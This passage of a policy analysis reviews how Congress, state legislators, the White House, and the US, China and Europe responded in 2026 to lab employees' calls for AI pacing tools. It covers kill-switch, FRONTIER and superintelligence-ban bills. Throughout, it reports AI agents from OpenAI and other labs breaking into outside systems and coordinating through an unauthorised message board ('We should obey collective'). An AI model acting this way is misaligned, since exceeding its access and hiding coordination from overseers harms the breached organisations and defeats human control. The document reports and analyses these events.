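Members of Congress disliked the administration's improvised approach. On 18 June, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu and Scott Franklin asked Lutnick to explain his legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). Within five weeks, Obernolte and Franklin were sponsoring one bill to replace that approach with a set procedure, and Lieu was sponsoring another.

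Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925. The bill had four more sponsors, two from each party, when Obernolte's office announced it on 23 July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, publish reports when they release new models, and report incidents. The government would license private organisations to check on developers. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one the developer used only internally. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes these powers, and its title criticises how little the bill does to set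 up the office that would carry them out.

The power over internal use is the part of the bill most relevant to pacing, because in an emergency the Secretary could stop a lab from using an unreleased model to build a better one. It still would not be a pacing mechanism, since it applies to one developer's model at a time and does not limit how fast a lab may improve its models outside an emergency.

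The bill might also miss some important models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training and any later substantial modification. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. The definition would exclude a powerful model trained with fewer operations, although a company that has started training one model above the threshold would count as a frontier developer.

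The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would stop states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits or incident reports. One national system could make it easier to slow several labs at once. But if Congress made the rules too weak, states could no longer pass stronger ones in those areas, as Illinois did in 2026 when it required outside safety audits.

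Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, also on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order developers to use it. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a graduated response, from a slowdown to a full shutdown.

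"Slowdown" has a different meaning here than in the debate about pacing. The Secretary might limit who can use a system or what it can do, but a lab that complied could keep training a stronger one. The bill would, however, require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records, which would be useful to any future inspectors.

Both bills came out before 28 July, so the employees' statement cannot explain them. The dates also show why a sponsor's stated reasons are weak evidence. Lieu's office cited the Hugging Face breach when it announced the kill switch bill, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July. That was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Lieu's other reason, the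 June export controls, fits the dates much better.

### How Congress responded

Representative Josh Gottheimer gave the statement its clearest support in Congress when he endorsed it on 4 August. Most of his colleagues who wanted action based their case on the breach and later disclosures that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also got into other organisations' systems.

Lieu said on 6 August that Congress should pass the kill switch bill "this year" because AI models were already hacking companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Eight days later he argued for it at greater length in an opinion article, *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI's model had not been malicious and was "just trying to finish its homework", which he found more worrying because somebody could give the next model a harmful goal. He also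 complained that when the government restricted Anthropic's models, it had no options between doing nothing and a shutdown, but he did not mention the employees.

Lieu cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a way to shut down their systems. This is encouraging for the bill but is weak evidence that voters support pacing, since people can want an off switch without wanting AI development to slow down.

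In *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026), Trahan said the breach could be the first in a series of worsening accidents. In late August one of her co-sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, tried to strengthen the FRONTIER Act. He wanted a House committee to take it up in September and add language on containment, meaning measures to keep a model inside its test environment. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) linked his proposal to the breach. The proposal's content supports that link, because better containment is an obvious response to models that escape and the employees had not asked for it.

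Other members of Congress wanted to question the companies. On 10 August, Greg Casar led a group of House members who asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the chief executives, according to his office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). They cited dangers to security and to millions of jobs. IAPP reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Sam Altman about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate OpenAI's role in the breach.

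Bernie Sanders and Casar went furthest, announcing a bill on 3 September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. A company that broke the ban or the pause would face what they call "the corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

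*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence very broadly. The definition includes any AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator could apply it to models that people already use. The sponsors may intend this, but companies would then have to recall current products.

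The Philadelphia Inquirer presented Sanders's bill as an echo of the employees' petition. This is partly right, because Sanders had quoted the labs' own scientists when he told the companies to pause in August. But his office's September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses different evidence. It reproduces messages that OpenAI's agents sent to each other during the breach, such as "We should obey collective", and quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop development if it became unsafe. Sanders and Casar complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises, which was a little harsh on OpenAI because it had paused some of its training.

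The petition probably gave Sanders a useful argument for something he wanted anyway, which went much further than the signatories' request.

The table shows how far the three bills had got and what their sponsors gave as reasons.

| Bill | Progress | Reasons the sponsors gave |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, but not on the House floor by 17 September | The need for national rules, and later the breach |
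| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July | The breach and the export controls on Anthropic |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced on 3 September as forthcoming | The breach, similar incidents and the companies' own promises |

None of them appears to have passed either chamber by early December. Committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor.

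The employees may have influenced legislators who did not mention them. Voters understand a story about escaped AI agents more easily than a petition about "governance tools", so a legislator persuaded by the petition might still choose to talk about the breach. But everything in the FRONTIER and kill switch bills can be explained without the petition, and even Sanders and Casar did not propose what the signatories had asked for.

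### State lawmakers asked the labs instead

Also on 3 September, five state legislators asked all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The labs would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would be able to verify their compliance. The legislators were the lead sponsors of frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

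The legislators wrote that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. That phrase is almost the title of the July statement, though the legislators did not name the employees. Like the signatories, they were concerned about verification and assumed that labs have to slow down together. Of all the official responses in the United States, this one draws the most on the signatories' description of the problem.

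The timing of the lawmakers' appeal owes more to other events than to the employees' statement. METR had published its investigation of the breach a week earlier, and the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* linked the appeal to new reports of how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. It also mentioned GPT-6 Astra, released that day, which was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking skill. Sanders and Casar used the same details of the breach in their announcement that day. The published investigation, which quoted the agents, seems to have moved politicians more than the employees' general warning did.

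The appeal also reversed the employees' request, so each group was asking the other to act first, and both had a point. In July, lab staff had asked the government for help because their companies could not easily coordinate. In September, legislators asked the companies to coordinate because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

The legislators said their proposal would not replace state, federal or international action. They did not say how labs could negotiate a joint slowdown without breaking competition law, and a state legislature cannot exempt them from the federal Sherman Act. By early December the labs had proposed several limits but had not agreed on a framework like the one the legislators proposed.

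### "We can't pause"

The White House does not appear to have replied directly to the July statement. Altman said he had discussed pacing with officials there, but they have not published their own account of the conversation.

Other remarks suggest that the administration was unsympathetic to slowing down. On 4 September, Trump deflected questions about AI safety, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that China was the only real rival. Around the same time, his officials won unanimous support from the Group of 20 for guidelines favouring lighter regulation of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

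Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was blunter on 8 September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he told Breitbart, in an interview that Curi and colleagues quote. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

Bessent rejected a pause, which the signatories had not requested, so his answer leaves open whether the administration would fund pacing tools. His reasoning may even support funding them. If the only obstacle to slowing down is that China would not, the United States would gain a lot from a reliable way to check whether China had slowed down. Such tools would be less useful to a government that was certain of losing from any slowdown, but Bessent's reason was China's behaviour, which can change.

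His last sentence is harder to answer. Someone who thinks nothing matters more than staying ahead will want to keep racing unless the United States can both verify an agreement and keep its lead. China has little reason to sign an agreement that preserves that lead.

The administration also dismissed the companies' request for an exemption from competition law. That left them without permission to slow down together, and the government had not offered to coordinate a slowdown itself.

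### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping nevertheless held two rounds of talks that covered AI. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These were the most concrete results of the talks.

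An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese company and the Chinese government had to decide whether it was under attack. It would not show either government how fast the other's labs were advancing. The dialogue could eventually cover that, but talks alone would not let either side verify the other's claims, and neither government is known to have promised to let the other inspect its data centres or to slow down its own labs.

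Trump, China and Bessent gave slightly different accounts of the November talks in Shenzhen. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

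Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but an agreement that exists only in one official's spoken account is hard to enforce because the other side can deny it or remember it differently. Even a written version would limit how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it. The phrase "always under human control" addresses the signatories' fears more directly, but a country could endorse it without changing anything its labs do.

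The September dialogue matches the statement's request for an international effort more closely than any other part of US policy, and it came less than two months after the statement. But there are strong alternative explanations. The breach had shown why countries might need to warn each other about escaped agents, and the two governments had many other reasons to meet. No American or Chinese official appears to have cited the employees. At most, the petition made the subject slightly easier for Trump to discuss, because he could tell supporters in the industry that their own engineers had asked for it, though he is not known to have done so.

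### Britain, the European Union and China

The signatories addressed only the US government, so other governments had no particular duty to answer. Britain, the European Union and China do not appear to have replied formally.

Britain already had some of the expertise that a pacing mechanism would need. The columnist Parmy Olson, quoted by The Week, called Britain's AI Security Institute the best-funded body of its kind in the world and said it was the only government agency that Anthropic had trusted with Mythos. The institute tests models for dangerous skills, which could help governments decide when a slowdown should begin. But it was doing this before July, so its work cannot count as a response to the statement.

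The European Union was moving in the opposite direction. On 27 July, the day before the employees published their statement, an amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect, postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). When EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told them about plans to spend about €30 billion on seven large computing centres. Europe was worried about falling behind in AI, so it was unlikely to sponsor a slowdown.

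Chinese officials became more openly worried in the autumn. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi (2026), published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle.

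These warnings weaken the assumption that China would refuse to discuss a slowdown, although an essay does not commit the government to anything. China also sought to protect its own position in October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models and computing clusters. Both countries were warning about loss of control while trying to keep their best technology from each other, which will make it harder to exchange the information that verification requires.

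### Has anyone started building the tools?

In June, Anthropic listed four missing parts of a pacing mechanism. The table matches each part with the closest action a government had taken or proposed by early December.

| Missing part | Closest government action | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A way to verify that others have slowed | The FRONTIER Act's licensed outside verifiers | The bill has not passed, and it would regulate safety, not speed |
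| An agreed trigger | Classified American tests of hacking skill | They identify models for voluntary sharing and do not trigger a slowdown |
| An agreed condition for resuming | The Commerce Department's decision to let Mythos 5 return | It concerned one company's release, and no other country had agreed to it |
| Somebody to adjudicate | The US-China dialogue on AI | It gives the two sides somewhere to argue but nobody to decide |

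The classified tests, the return of Mythos 5 and the FRONTIER Act all predate the statement. Only the dialogue came after it, and it is the least technical of the four.

None of this resembles Project Vela, the American programme for detecting nuclear tests. A comparable programme for AI would have a budget, a responsible agency, and engineers paid to work out how inspectors could confirm what a data centre was doing without stealing the company's secrets. Some government may be doing such work in secret. The American tests of hacking skill are classified, and outsiders might not hear about verification research at the same agencies. But secret work would satisfy only part of the request, because other countries would also have to trust the tools.

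Four months is a short time to create a government programme, especially in an election year, so the lack of one by December is weak evidence that the petition failed. It is stronger evidence that the government did not treat the request as urgent, because the same administration restricted two named models only ten days after its June order.

### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Investors seem to have expected consequences. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report that technology shares fell by $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. They think the result could bring a federal standard for AI, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, but do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

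Congressional oversight could change first, because it does not need the president's consent. Casar had to ask a Republican speaker for hearings with chief executives, but from January, Democrats will run the committees and can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. They could ask the labs how much of their research is now done by AI, and the administration what its model-sharing framework contains. Neither answer has been fully public, and both would help anyone designing a pacing mechanism.

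Legislation will be harder because sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that this Congress has not passed, and Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so a bill would need many Republican votes. The FRONTIER and kill switch bills both have Republican sponsors, but the Sanders-Casar ban was announced without any, and Trump would very likely veto it.

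The signatories' own request might be easier to pass than any of the three, because it would require only money and an agency to spend it. Congress could fund verification research through an annual spending bill, which a president is more reluctant to veto than a separate AI bill. Congress would not have to decide whether AI development should slow down, or persuade Bessent that China would agree. Nobody in Congress appears to have proposed this yet.
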